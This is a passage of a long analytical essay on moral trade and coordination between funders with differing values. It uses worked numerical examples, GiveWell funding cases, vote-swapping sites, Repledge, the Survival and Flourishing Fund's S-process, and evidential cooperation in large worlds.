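Christiano also doubts that secrecy helps as much as it seems to. If others have a 5% chance of detecting a misdeed rather than a 50% chance, he expects those who do detect it to react about ten times as strongly, partly because they have so few other chances to learn how someone behaves unobserved. The expected damage to the wrongdoer is then about the same, since 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 × 10. The factor of ten is a rough guess, and the argument is weaker for a funder that plans to spend all its money and close next year.

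This kind of integrity permits some broken promises, because Christiano weighs the harm of breaking one, which is often very large, against other harms. That may not reassure a partner because, as *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* points out, someone who abhors lying is easier to trust than someone who avoids it to protect their reputation.

About six years after writing the post, Christiano still broadly endorsed it, but with less conviction and more sympathy for moral norms that don't rest on consequences. He had also become reluctant to retaliate against people who wronged him unless they had accepted that possibility beforehand, for example by signing a contract or putting down a deposit. Two funders who share this reluctance should agree on the penalty for a breach before they start.

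### Paying for what would have happened anyway

L can lose out even if S keeps every promise, because S might have changed from B to B2 without the deal. L gives up 10, and the change is worth 70 to L. If *q* is the chance that S would have changed anyway, the deal gains L 70 × (1 − *q*) on average. L comes out ahead on average if *q* is below 6/7, or about 86%, so L can strongly suspect that S would have changed anyway and still accept.

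Smaller gains leave much less room for doubt. If S's change were worth only 20 to L, the deal would stop being worthwhile for L once *q* passed 50%. If it were worth 12, the limit would be about 17%. Doubts about honesty lower the expected value further. If L thinks there is a 50% chance that S would have changed anyway and, separately, a 70% chance that S will keep its word, a change worth 70 has an expected value of 24.5, which still justifies giving up 10, but a change worth 20 has an expected value of only 7.

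Contracts can do little about this. A court could establish from S's accounts that S paid for B2, but not what S would have paid for if it had never met L. S may not know either. Ord says Paul might be sure that he wasn't about to become a vegetarian this year, but much less sure about later years. He adds that the problem could be worse if Paul were known to be interested in moral trade and such trades often concerned vegetarianism. Presumably Paul would then have a reason to put off giving up meat until somebody offered him something in return.

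Donors already wait for each other to fund charities they both support. *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, a 2014 post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a case in which Alice and Bob would each be willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to give, she can leave the gap to him and spend her money elsewhere, and Bob can do the same to her. Each therefore has a reason to hide their plans and wait.

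GiveWell faced a real case of this problem that year. A donor revealed that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI could use $6.3 million in total, while the donor, whose values differed slightly, preferred up to $8.3 million. GiveWell could have counted the gift towards its own target, leaving SCI with $6.3 million, the same amount as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have received about $7.3 million. They settled on $6.8 million, halfway between those two amounts, so that donors would not come to regret being open about their plans.

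In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman objects to treating other donors as opponents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when they haven't started to defect. The objection is fair when donors want the same things, but weaker when their values differ, because each may then sincerely believe the world is better if the other pays.

### How well funders can judge the alternative

GiveWell has probably put more effort than most funders into estimating what would happen without its money. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) covers a program that gives children preventive medicine during the malaria season. GiveWell put the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for the program if GiveWell didn't at 20% in Sokoto, a state in Nigeria, and at 65% in Togo. Partly for this reason, it rated the program about 30 times as cost-effective as giving people cash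 in Sokoto, but only 11 times in Togo. When a reader asked where the percentages came from, a staff member called them "necessarily subjective guesses".

If L thinks there is a 65% chance that S would make a change anyway, L should give up 10 for the change if it is worth 70, but not if it is worth 20. But such estimates can be badly wrong. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025), GiveWell used to assume that 5–10% of young children would have mosquito nets without the mass campaigns it funds. After looking at surveys and talking to experts, it raised the figure to 25–30%.

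Projects that a funder turned down give better evidence. GiveWell's *Would other organizations have funded AMF’s bednet distributions if AMF hadn’t?* (2016) examined five net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered but not funded. Another funder soon committed money to one of them. Two went ahead six to nine months later than they otherwise would have, and in the other two places people waited about 18 and 36 months for nets. GiveWell concluded that the foundation was mostly not displacing other funders' money, but warned that the five cases might be unusual, since whatever made the foundation withdraw could also have put off other funders.

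Other funders may not answer frankly when asked directly. GiveWell (2024) paid the Center for Global Development, a think tank, $197,000 to find out why others don't fund the programs GiveWell supports, and worried that officials might be less candid if they expected their answers to become public. Those funders had no particular reason to mislead GiveWell. S would have more reason to mislead, because its side of a bargain would depend on its answer.

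### Instalments and deposits

Paying in stages limits how much either side can lose. If L and S each pay a quarter of the money every three months, and check the other's payment before making the next, L gains only 2.5 from a breach before S stops. The next round also comes sooner, so a funder with a yearly weight of 0.5 has a quarterly weight of about 0.84, far above the 1/7 it needs. Staging works badly for projects that are useless until finished, such as a shelter. Each side can also still gain by skipping the final payment.

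Staged payments can also occasionally help with counterfactual trust. The American government's freeze on foreign aid in January 2025 left several malaria campaigns short of money that might later be restored. GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps* describes about $3.2 million in support for preparations in six African countries, mostly through recoverable grants, under which unused money would be returned if American funding resumed. It resumed in time everywhere except Cameroon, where GiveWell made a further grant, paid monthly, to the health organization Jhpiego. Under the terms in GiveWell's *Jhpiego — Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention Implementation in Cameroon*, Jhpiego has to confirm before each payment that no other source will cover the cost.

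This qualifies Ord's pessimism about contracts. Funders can use a contract to address one counterfactual, that a third party would have paid, by waiting to see whether it does. L could use a similar clause to end its obligation if another donor offered to pay for B2. But no such clause can show whether S itself would have switched without the deal, because S can hold back until L has signed.

A deposit, or escrow, gives each side something to lose even in the last round, which makes it useful to funders who expect transformative AI soon. L gives money to a third party and forfeits the money if L breaks the deal. Each unit of money is worth 10 to L, so if an auditor is certain to catch a breach, a deposit of one unit cancels the temptation. If the auditor has only a 20% chance of catching it, L must deposit five units, half its yearly budget, and can't spend that money while the third party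 holds it.

The parties also have to decide who gets a forfeited deposit. If it goes to S, S has a reason to make false accusations. If it goes to research on preventing wars, which L values at 3 per unit, L loses only 7 on each unit, so the deposit has to be over 40% larger. A deposit does not help with counterfactual trust, since the third party would not know when to keep the money.

### Monitors and public terms

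Outside monitors are most useful when breaches would otherwise stay hidden. Cutting the delay in detecting a breach from three rounds to one reduces the weight that L needs from 0.52 to 0.14. Self-reporting can be much less reliable than outside monitoring, even when no one is dishonest. A GiveWell-funded study in Kenya suggested that far fewer people were chlorinating their water than the charity Evidence Action's routine monitoring indicated. The two organizations then commissioned independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi, and GiveWell decided not to renew its funding for the program under review, although it still supports chlorine dispensers elsewhere.

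Grants leave receipts, so a monitor can check them fairly easily. It is harder to verify a promise not to campaign for something, or a promise about how carefully a researcher will work. A monitor who checks only the grant can also miss other movements of money. S might pay for B2 in full while the charity that receives the grant shifts its own unrestricted funds to B. To catch this, the monitor would have to see the charity's whole budget.

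Publishing the terms of a promise lets more people notice a breach and makes the breach more embarrassing, but that doesn't always get funders to pay. The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, cut country grants it had already approved by nearly $1.5 billion because key donors paid late, according to the Center for Global Development.

Publishing plans early can also stop donors from each waiting for the others to give first. In 2014 GiveWell and Good Ventures settled and announced Good Ventures' grants before the main giving season. If they had waited, Good Ventures could have topped up each charity to an exact target, and smaller donors' choices would have made almost no difference. If L and S each published a grant plan before they began to negotiate, the plans would be some evidence of what each had intended, though a funder that expected the negotiations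 could write its plan with them in mind.

### Short terms and reputation

Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest when a deal lasts a year or so. If S has a 20% chance each year of switching to B2 for its own reasons, the chance that it would have switched is 59% by the fourth year and 87% by the ninth. L would be wasting its concession from the ninth year on, or from the fourth if S's change were worth only 20.

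Factual trust, on the other hand, benefits from a long relationship. Funders can get some of both by making one-year deals that they expect to renew, and by asking each time what each side would now do alone. That question gets harder to answer with every renewal, because last year's grants are a reasonable guide to S's independent plans only before the first deal. After that, the deal influences the grants.

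This leaves the parties relying on each other's word. Ord expects counterfactual trust to work best between friends, or people of known character, who can believe each other's sincere judgments about what they would otherwise have done. Funders in a small field may know each other that well. GiveWell (2025) found something similar in its malaria work. Alex Bowles called uncertainty about other funders' plans a key challenge of the year, and credited relationships built over the previous couple of years with helping GiveWell get information quickly.

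It is harder to check whether a funder is honest about what it would have done without a deal than whether it pays on time. Failed negotiations offer one of the few tests. If S says it will fund B unless L makes a concession, L refuses, and S funds B2 instead, L has some reason to doubt S's next claim. S might honestly have changed its mind once, but L should find that explanation much less believable the third time.

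## Conditional pledges and joint funds for many donors

Hundreds of donors can't get to know each other well enough to rely on trust, as two funders can. Many Anthropic employees will soon have money to give, and any who wanted to make a moral trade would first have to find someone who wanted the other side of it. In 2016 the website Make Mine Count paired Americans who wanted to exchange votes, but only 610 of the 2,319 people who opened accounts got a partner, according to *Vote Pairing is a Cost-Effective Political Intervention*.

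Large groups also have a free-rider problem that pairs don't. In a pair, the deal ends if either member drops out, so each has a reason to stay. In a group of hundreds, the others may carry on without someone who leaves, and that person still benefits without contributing.

### Moral public goods

Forethought calls something a moral public good if many people want it to exist for moral reasons but none of them values it enough to pay for it alone. Its examples include reducing existential risk, relieving poverty and improving animal welfare. Nobody can exclude people who didn't pay from the benefit, because all they wanted was for the good to exist.

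Suppose four donors have $1 million each. Each has a favorite project that the other three consider worthless, but all four see some value in research on preventing wars. Each donor values a dollar spent on their own favorite at 1 and a dollar spent on this research at 0.4. If they act alone, each funds their favorite and gets a value of 1 million. If all four fund the research instead, each gets 0.4 × 4 million = 1.6 million.

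The gain grows with the number of donors. In Forethought's example, a million people each value a private project a thousand times as much as a shared one. If they all fund the shared project instead, each gets a million times as much of it as they could have paid for alone, making each a thousand times better off by their own values. Two parties who adjust their separate projects to suit each other can gain far less. Even if each project served both sets of values almost perfectly, each party would only double what it had.

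But a donor who drops out does better. If three of the four donors fund the research and the fourth funds a favorite, the fourth gets 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 million. The other three get 1.2 million each, which is more than the 1 million they would each get by acting alone, so they have a reason to continue. If a second donor leaves, the remaining two get only 0.8 million each from the research and would do better to stop.

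Forethought considers three ways to stop people from free-riding like this. Governments can tax everyone. Communities can use social norms to shame people into paying, but this probably only works in groups of up to hundreds or thousands of people. People can also sign voluntary contracts, which looked promising at first, but Forethought found that the free-rider problem would be surprisingly hard to escape this way, even with help from superintelligent AI. AI safety donors can't tax each other, but there may be few enough of them for social norms to work.

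The argument also assumes that people will give more to a shared project when others multiply the effect of their gift. Forethought notes that people today seem to give away a fixed share of their money regardless of how much good the money does, and coordination wouldn't change how much such people give. Other donors may prefer to coordinate with a smaller group. A suffering-focused donor might gain more by joining 50 people who care a lot about s-risks than by joining 500 to fund something they all mildly like.

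### Matching offers and conditional bids

Donors can discourage free-riding by making their gifts depend on what others give. The most familiar way is a matching offer, but some matching offers don't change how much the charity receives. *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* describes a foundation that finds a charity with a $5 million funding gap. The foundation offers to match gifts up to $2.5 million and plans to fill whatever gap remains. If small donors give $1 million, the foundation pays $1 million as the match and $3 million afterwards. If they give nothing, it pays the full $5 million. The charity gets $5 million either way, so the small donors' gifts only save the foundation money.

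A match can be real if the matching donor has no preference between two charities. *Matching donation funds and the problem of illusory matching* gives the example of the Against Malaria Foundation and MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI. If many small donors think one of the two is far better, the matching donor can divide the money according to their gifts. The small donors then move extra money to the cause they prefer, and the matching donor considers the outcome just as good.

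When several donors make conditional offers at once, they can end up waiting for each other. If Ann will give only after Ben does, and Ben only after Ann, neither gives. In *Expressive Negotiation over Donations to Charities*, Conitzer and Sandholm propose a market to solve this. Each donor submits a bid stating how much they value money going to each charity and how much they would pay for a given overall result. A computer looks for a set of payments that satisfies every bid. Everyone commits at the same time, so nobody has to go first.

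In the example with four donors, each could bid to pay up to 40% of the total the research receives, with a limit of $1 million. Four payments of $1 million satisfy every bid, because each is 25% of the total. If only two donors took part, one of them would have to pay at least half, which is more than 40%, so the computer would collect nothing.

Computing the best set of payments can be extremely hard when bids are complicated. Conitzer and Sandholm show that the problem becomes manageable if, roughly, each extra dollar to a charity is worth no more to a donor than the one before.

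Getting honest bids is harder. Suppose one of the four donors pretends to value the research at only 0.2 per dollar, and so offers at most 20% of the total. The others still pay $3 million. The dishonest donor pays $750,000 (20% of the $3.75 million total) and spends the other $250,000 on a favorite project. This is worth 0.4 × 3.75 + 0.25 = 1.75 million to the donor, compared with 1.6 million for an honest bid. But if all four donors do the same, their bids cover at most 80% of any total, and the research gets nothing. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that, even with a single charity, no voluntary market of this kind can both reward honest bidding and always reach an efficient result.

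An all-or-nothing pledge is simpler. If nobody pays until all four donors have signed, a donor who refuses ends up with 1 million instead of 1.6 million. However, one stubborn donor can then block the project, and a large group is likely to include one. A lower threshold avoids this but lets some donors free-ride again. Forethought analyzed one contract that takes effect only if enough people join, and found that larger groups were more likely to fund the shared good because the larger gains outweighed the greater difficulty of coordinating. It warns that this might not be true of other mechanisms.

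### Dividing gifts between overlapping causes

In *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (2023), Felix Brandt and colleagues take the size of each gift as given and look for the best way to divide it among charities. They assume that donors have Leontief preferences, meaning that each donor has ideal proportions for the charities they support and judges the result by whichever charity falls furthest short of those proportions.

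For example, Dana wants alignment research and AI welfare research to receive equal amounts, while Eli wants AI welfare research and animal advocacy to receive equal amounts. Each has $12,000 to give. If both split their gifts evenly, AI welfare research gets $12,000 and the other two causes get $6,000 each. Under the coordinated rule, Dana gives $8,000 to alignment and $4,000 to AI welfare, while Eli gives $4,000 to AI welfare and $8,000 to animal advocacy, so every cause gets $8,000. Both donors are better off, and each gives only to causes they support.

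Under these assumptions, no group of donors can gain by redirecting their gifts or lying about their preferences, so donors don't need to trust each other much. But the assumptions are strong. Dana, for example, would have to see no value in an extra dollar for alignment research whenever AI welfare research had received less. The model also leaves out donors who would pay to stop each other's projects, so it doesn't cover L and S, with their shelters and their campaign against settling space.

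### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund already combines the judgments of people with different views, using a method it calls the S-process. Charities apply, and a panel of recommenders assesses them. For each charity, a recommender states how valuable the first dollars would be and how quickly that value would fall as the charity received more. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers. The funder decides how much weight to give each recommender, and software calculates the resulting grants. The funder can then make final adjustments.

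Suppose two recommenders each direct half of the money, and one is enthusiastic about a project on s-risks while the other thinks it is worthless. If the fund averaged their scores, the project might lose to a mediocre one, but the first recommender can still support it from their own half. The fund designed this process to favor grants that excite at least one recommender over grants that everyone mildly likes. Robustness screening does nearly the reverse, because it lets any one view block a project.

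The 2025 round had a main track and two smaller tracks, Freedom and Fairness, each with its own recommenders. The animal welfare round that the fund added for 2026 similarly sets money aside for animal charities, so they don't have to compete with AI safety for it.

Recommenders can still free-ride on each other. A recommender who expects a colleague to support a charity has a reason to rate it low and save money for something else. Their discussions may discourage this but can't rule it out.

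The process is also mainly a way for one donor to hedge, since most of the money is Jaan Tallinn's and the recommenders can't take their shares elsewhere. Other donors, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, have also used it. It could support real bargains if donors with different values each contributed their own money and chose their own recommenders.

### Vote pairing

Voters have tried exchanges like these on a much larger scale than donors have. In the 2000 American presidential election, many supporters of Ralph Nader, the Green Party candidate, in closely contested states preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. Several websites paired them with Gore supporters in states where the result was not in doubt. The Nader supporter would vote for Gore, which might affect who won, and the Gore supporter would vote for Nader, whose party needed 5% of the national vote to qualify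 for federal funding. Ord notes that such sites appeared again in 2004.

Judge Fisher's opinion in *Porter v. Bowen* (2007) describes voteswap2000.com, a vote-swapping website that matched 5,041 people. Four days after the site opened, California's secretary of state threatened its owners with prosecution, and they switched off the matching. Nearly seven years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the threat had violated the constitutional right to free speech. The court distinguished swapping votes from selling them because the people who swapped made no private profit. It found no evidence of fraud, although the secret ballot made it impossible to check whether anyone had kept their promise.

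Vote pairing also provides unusually direct evidence on counterfactual trust. Coppock (2018), in *A Field Experimental Test of Vote Swapping*, expected swaps to change few votes, since third-party supporters willing to swap would probably have backed the major candidate anyway. In 2016, the website TrumpTraders.org randomly left 500 of 4,500 willing third-party supporters without a partner and tried to match the rest as usual. In a survey after the election, 25% of those left without a partner said they had voted for Hillary Clinton, compared with 57% of those the site had tried to match.

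If these figures are right, the offer of a swap changed a lot of votes, although some of the promised votes would have gone to Clinton anyway. But only 218 people answered the survey. In the group that went through matching, 37% said they had completed a swap, compared with 15% of the other group. This 22-point difference is too small to explain the 32-point difference in votes, so chance or differences in who replied may have inflated the result.

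A market for donors could run the same test by randomly turning down one proposed deal in ten and later checking what those donors did with their money. This would show how often donors were seeking something in return for donations they would have made anyway, though not what any particular donor would have done without a deal.

### Repledge

Eric Zolt, a tax law professor, and two colleagues designed Repledge to cancel out opposing political donations, the way Rebecca and Christopher cancelled out theirs. Members would pledge money to a presidential candidate and also name a charity. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees American campaign finance, gives an example in *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015). Members pledge a total of $1,000 to candidate X and $700 to candidate Y. Repledge would match $700 from each side and send the $1,400 to the members' charities. X would get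 the remaining $300.

Each fund drive would last one or two weeks. A payment company would place a hold on each member's credit card for the amount pledged, so nobody could withdraw a pledge after that. Members would therefore need very little factual trust in one another.

Ord reports that the FEC split 3–3 on the plan, while Pelc says the commission eventually approved it and that Repledge never ran because it lacked money. Both accounts are correct but describe different years. The FEC's *Certification* (2012) records votes on two draft opinions in May 2012. Each failed 3–3 because approval required four votes, and the same two groups of commissioners opposed each other both times. The first draft, which the commission circulated with its *Public Comments on Draft Advisory Opinions* (2012), would have allowed the plan.

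Repledge applied again, and in November 2015, a month after Ord's article came out, the FEC approved the plan for use in the 2016 election. Zolt put the cost of running the platform in 2012 at $2 million, mostly for setting up credit card payments, though Pelc thinks it could now be done for a fraction of that.

Repledge would not have solved the problem of counterfactual trust. A supporter of Y who planned to give $100 to Oxfam and nothing to the campaign could pledge the $100 to Y and name Oxfam as her charity. If Repledge matched her pledge, Oxfam would still get her $100, and X would lose $100. As long as Y's side pledged less than X's, Repledge would match all of Y's pledges, so the trick would cost her only the fee of about 1%. If X's supporters suspected that many people were doing this, they would do better to give to X directly.

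The plan also canceled donations only one to one. Ord suggests letting donors name their own rates. For example, Rebecca might agree to cancel each dollar of her donation if the other side cancels at least 80 cents, while Christopher asks for at least 90 cents. A deal is possible because 0.8 × 0.9 is less than 1. If both demanded $1.20, no rate would satisfy them. Ord thinks a first attempt should keep to one-to-one exchanges, since custom rates would complicate it a lot.

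### What AI safety donors could use

Ord knew of no legal obstacle to a site like Repledge for causes other than elections. L and S could use such a site to cancel out their spending on the original shelters (A) and the campaign against settling space (B), and send the money to research on preventing wars (C) instead. If each had 10 units, all 20 would go to C and each funder would get 60. Screening would give the same result, but the site would assure each funder that the other was taking part.

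The site would also benefit both sides when L has 18 units and S has 2, although L would reject screening in that case. It would cancel 2 units from each side and send those 4 units to C, leaving 16 for A. L would get 160 + 12 = 172 instead of 164, and S would get −128 + 12 = −116 instead of −124. Direct bargaining did far better for S, giving L 180 and S −20, because L agreed to build its shelters differently, which a site that only cancels donations can't arrange.

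Such a site would probably attract few AI safety donors, because not many of them fund directly opposed campaigns. Conditional pledges seem more useful, especially for the many Anthropic employees who may each want to give a moderate amount. In a group of 50, each could pledge $100,000 to a shared project on condition that at least 40 sign, and leave the money with a payment company until the deadline. They would not need special software or detailed knowledge of each other's values. Up to ten could still free-ride by not signing, but in a group that small their colleagues might well find out.

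For large funders, a version of the S-process is the most promising option. If L and S only pooled their money and each appointed a recommender, one recommender would fund A and the other would fund B, as before. But if the recommenders could also rate projects as harmful, and had to rate the modified shelters (A2) alongside the originals, the fund's staff could see from the ratings that L could spare S most of the harm by funding A2 instead, while giving up little. The staff could then look for a concession of similar value that S could make in return. As in direct bargaining, both sides would have a reason to exaggerate, so the staff would need to check the ratings against each donor's past grants.

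## Cooperation without an agreement

Pledges and joint funds need written terms. People with different values can also cooperate without discussing terms, if each avoids seriously harming the other for a small gain and expects the same in return.

Tomasik defends a rule of this kind in *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014). He argues that we should help people with other values when we can help them a lot with little sacrifice, and give up small gains for ourselves that would seriously harm them. In his view, the rule applies more strongly to powerful groups. If a group works against us, he thinks we should stop helping it until it cooperates again.

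Tomasik's example is a university fair where fans of two text editors, Emacs and Vi, each run a booth. Each club thinks a recruit to the rival editor does half as much harm as a recruit to its own does good. An hour spent on its own booth brings a club 15 recruits. An hour spent on publicity for the whole fair brings each club 10 recruits, which the club doing the work values at only 10 − 5 = 5. Both clubs therefore work on their own booths, and each ends up with a net value of 15 − 7.5 = 7.5. If both had publicized the fair, each would have had 20 − 10 = 10.

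L and S face the same problem with equal budgets. If both follow Tomasik's rule, L builds the modified shelters (A2) and S funds B2, since each side gives up little and spares the other a lot. Each then gets 80 without meeting the other. Tomasik also applies the rule to space settlement, and advises its supporters to work on making it more humane and better governed rather than more likely.

### Which reasons need someone to notice

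Tomasik argues that the rule makes sense even for people who don't care about the other side's values. His main reasons, applied to L, are as follows.

| Reason for L to help S | How it serves L | Must anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | S returns the favor later | Yes, S |
| Gratitude | S's staff feel loyal to L | Yes, S |
| Reputation | Others think L is fair and treat it better | Yes, third parties |
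| Norms | More people adopt the habit, and some of them help L | Yes, someone |
| Moral uncertainty | L's own values may be mistaken | No |
| Similar reasoning | L's choice is evidence that others will help L | No |

The stronger reasons to cooperate without an agreement mostly depend on someone noticing the cooperation. Unlike the prospect of future deals, gratitude could support cooperation even in a final round of grants, because people often stay loyal when they have nothing more to gain. But gratitude is personal, so a foundation's next director may not feel it.

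Moral uncertainty can give L a reason to put some weight on S's values without involving S. L's staff might have held those values if they had been raised differently, and S's convictions are some evidence of what L would believe after more thought. But this is hedging rather than trade, and it gives L no reason to expect anything from S.

Tomasik still advises against secretly harming other groups' causes, because one slip could ruin a reputation and people often reveal more than they realize. He adds that nearly every culture has some version of the Golden Rule, which would be odd if following it were a losing policy. That argument is weaker because people can praise the rule in public and break it in private.

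### Choices as evidence

Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote the passage about similar reasoning in Tomasik's article, develops the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). He adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who called this kind of cooperation superrationality. Twenty players who can't communicate each choose between giving $2 to every other player and taking $5 for themselves. Taking the $5 is better for each player whatever the others do, but each gets $38 if everyone gives and only $5 if everyone takes.

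Suppose the other 19 players are exact copies of you in identical rooms. They will choose whatever you choose, so you get $38 if you give and $5 if you don't, and giving looks sensible. L can apply this reasoning to S only if four premises hold.

L and S must think alike about such choices, even though they want different things. If the reasons that persuade L to cooperate would probably persuade S too, L's decision is evidence about S's. It doesn't cause S to do anything, just as a wet umbrella is evidence of rain but doesn't cause it.

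L must also be uncertain about what S will do. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the players' cards and reliably tells you that 18 of the other 19 are taking the money. You then learn almost nothing new about them from your own choice, and you would do better to take the $5. Publishing grant plans early, which can help funders bargain openly, would weaken this reason to cooperate.

The third premise, evidential decision theory, is that L should choose the action it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen, given everything that action indicates about the world. Under the main rival theory, causal decision theory, L should consider only what the action causes.

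Finally, the evidence has to be strong enough to justify the cost. Let *p* be the chance that S cooperates if L does, and *q* the chance that S cooperates if L doesn't. L can expect 10 + 70*p* from cooperating and 20 + 70*q* from going its own way. Cooperating is better when

*p* − *q* > 10/70 = 1/7,

or about 14 percentage points. If S is 80% likely to make the same choice as L, whichever choice that is, then *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2. L can then expect 66 from cooperating and 34 from not cooperating. A 58% chance of a match would be just enough.

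The text editor clubs have much less to gain than L. Each gives up 10 for help worth 12.5, so *p* − *q* would have to be above 80 percentage points.

### Does L's choice really matter?

A causal decision theorist would say that L's choice can't affect S's, just as wetting an umbrella can't make it rain. Whatever S does, L gets 10 more by funding A. Oesterheld replies that a link through similar reasoning is different from a link through an outside cause. Two calculators given the same sum must show the same answer, and if L's reasoning leads it to cooperate, the same reasoning will lead S to cooperate too.

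Philosophers disagree about this. In Newcomb's problem, a highly reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave behind an open box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, and causal decision theory recommends taking both. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers favored taking both boxes and 20% favored taking only the closed one.

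No experiment can settle the question, because if L and S both cooperate, a causal decision theorist can always say that S would have done so anyway. An undecided L could average the value of cooperating under the two theories. If it gave each theory equal weight, it would need *p* − *q* to be above 2/7, or about 29 percentage points, to justify cooperating.

### How alike real people are

Oesterheld himself doubts that the argument often applies between people on Earth. They usually know a good deal about each other, they can reward and punish each other, and most don't reason this way. When Hofstadter ran a version of the game with 20 friends and colleagues, 14 chose the selfish option. One of them had lost sleep over it but found no reason to think his choice would affect anyone else's.

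Some experiments suggest that people treat their own choices as evidence, perhaps without realizing it. Oesterheld cites prisoner's dilemma studies in which 97% of participants defected when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. Someone who cared only about the effects of their choice would defect in all three cases, while someone who treated it as evidence might cooperate only when they didn't know the other player's choice. However, the usual explanation is that the participants were irrational.

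Fullhart's *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* is more optimistic about such cooperation in ordinary life. One vote in a safe American state almost never changes who wins. But people with similar backgrounds tend to vote alike, so a decision to vote is evidence that like-minded people in closely contested states will vote too. When the stakes are high, even a weak correlation can be enough reason to vote. A voter's choice can remain informative even when polls are available, since polls may reveal how similar that voter is to others.

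The voting example doesn't transfer easily to moral trade. Like-minded voters want the same candidate to win, but L needs to be similar to someone who wants something else. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), DiGiovanni argues that a person's decisions are plausibly linked much more closely to the decisions of people who share their values than to those of people who don't. If so, L's choice is mainly evidence about what other longtermists will choose, and they have no need to trade with L.

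### Cooperating with distant strangers

Because of these doubts, Oesterheld applies the argument mainly to a much larger population. The universe may be vast or infinite and contain many intelligent beings who will never meet us. Suppose a billion of them reason somewhat as we do, and our cooperating makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to do the same. We can then expect 10 million more to cooperate.

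This gives L a reason to help S even if S never helps L in return. Some distant beings probably share S's values and care what happens here, while others can promote L's values where they live. By helping S, L gains evidence that beings who reason similarly are helping values other than their own, including L's. Pretending to help would be pointless, because it would be evidence that those beings are pretending too.

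The obvious difficulty is that nobody knows what these beings want. Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own values are either, so we have no good reason to assume they deserve all our effort. Jim Buhler disagrees in a 2023 post, *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*. (ECL, or evidential cooperation in large worlds, is a later name for Oesterheld's idea.) Buhler thinks that two beings whose decisions are linked probably have similar origins and therefore similar values. The link is also fragile, since even a change of mood might break it. Someone who changed their priorities on this basis would therefore be more likely to give something away for nothing than to gain from trade.

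L knows what S wants but has little reason to think that their decisions are closely linked. There are so many distant strangers that links between L's decisions and some of theirs are more plausible, but L can only guess at their values. In both cases, L has a weaker reason to cooperate than with a partner who can see what L does and respond.

L and S would also have to settle on the same compromise without talking. With equal budgets, A2 and B2 are an obvious pair. When L has 18 units and S has 2, the Nash solution has S put its whole budget into L's shelters, which S is unlikely to think of unprompted. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows that the Nash solution can be stable among parties who treat their choices as evidence about each other, though a stable solution may still be hard to find. The paper also finds, in several simple examples, that the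 gains shrink as a party becomes less confident that the other exists.

### Rules simple enough to follow

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Gloor looks for rules that people could use in practice. (MSR is Oesterheld's abbreviation for the idea.) The simplest rule, which is nearly the same as Tomasik's, is to help other cooperators' values considerably when this requires little sacrifice, and not to harm them for a small gain. Gloor thinks this rule is unlikely to go wrong, even for people who reject the argument about distant beings. But he admits that it is very vague and that its gains would be "far from maximal" even if everyone followed it.

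The rule covers L's switch to A2, which makes L lose a tenth of what it gets from its shelters. The rule would never require S to give up its favorite project altogether, however much S would gain from the resulting deal.

Gloor's more ambitious proposal begins with the moral views we can observe on Earth, weighted by the number and influence of their interested supporters. Cooperators would ask those supporters which projects they value most. They would change their plans to do less harm, and look for projects that are good for most views but nobody's first choice. Each would then concentrate on whatever they could do better than the others. They might also spend an hour a month thinking about how to help a moral view picked at random.

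Gloor worries most that people will choose rules that suit themselves while believing they are being impartial. L might decide that everyone should support whatever most people in AI safety like, which would usually favor longtermists. S might decide that everyone should take special care not to harm minority views. Each would expect the other to arrive at the same rule, and neither would get the cooperation it expected. Gloor proposes choosing a rule that would benefit all the groups about equally if everyone followed it carefully.

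Gloor tentatively thinks that rules based on shared priorities are harder to misuse than rules that ask people to work on things they don't value, though the second kind can produce much larger gains. Funders face a similar choice between screening and packages. Gloor calls his proposals highly speculative and isn't convinced that the underlying theory should change what people do.

### Telling a bargain from one-sided generosity

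If L builds A2 every year while S keeps funding B, L gets 10 a year instead of the 20 it would get by acting alone, and S gets 90. L may think it is in an unspoken bargain when it is only making S a gift. Tomasik notes that this is hard to detect with large organizations, because the effects of a policy are diffuse and the organization might have adopted it anyway. He thinks Barack Obama's attempts to compromise with Republicans were an example, in which Obama kept making concessions and got nothing back.

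Suppose S switches to B2 a year after L switches to A2. S may be returning the favor, but it may also have changed its mind about B or avoid harming anyone as a matter of principle. L can check S's earlier grants and how S treats funders who have never done anything for it. If S has softened its campaigns against those funders too, L's concession probably wasn't the reason.

The best evidence is what S does when L stops. A fall in the stock market might force L to suspend its shelter program and later restart it with the cheaper original design. If S then goes back to B, it was probably reciprocating. If S carries on with B2, L may have been giving up 10 a year for something it would have got anyway.

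L could also stop on purpose to see what happens. But if S responded with a single year of B, L would get 90 and then 10 instead of 80 twice, a loss of 60 over the two years. S might also stop trusting L altogether.

An easier precaution is to explain each concession when making it. Tomasik points out that people often don't give credit for help because they assume that the helper already cared about their cause. L could tell S that it would have preferred the original shelters and chose the others for S's sake. This comes close to making an offer, but S doesn't have to sign anything. If S does nothing in return, L will know that a misunderstanding wasn't the reason.

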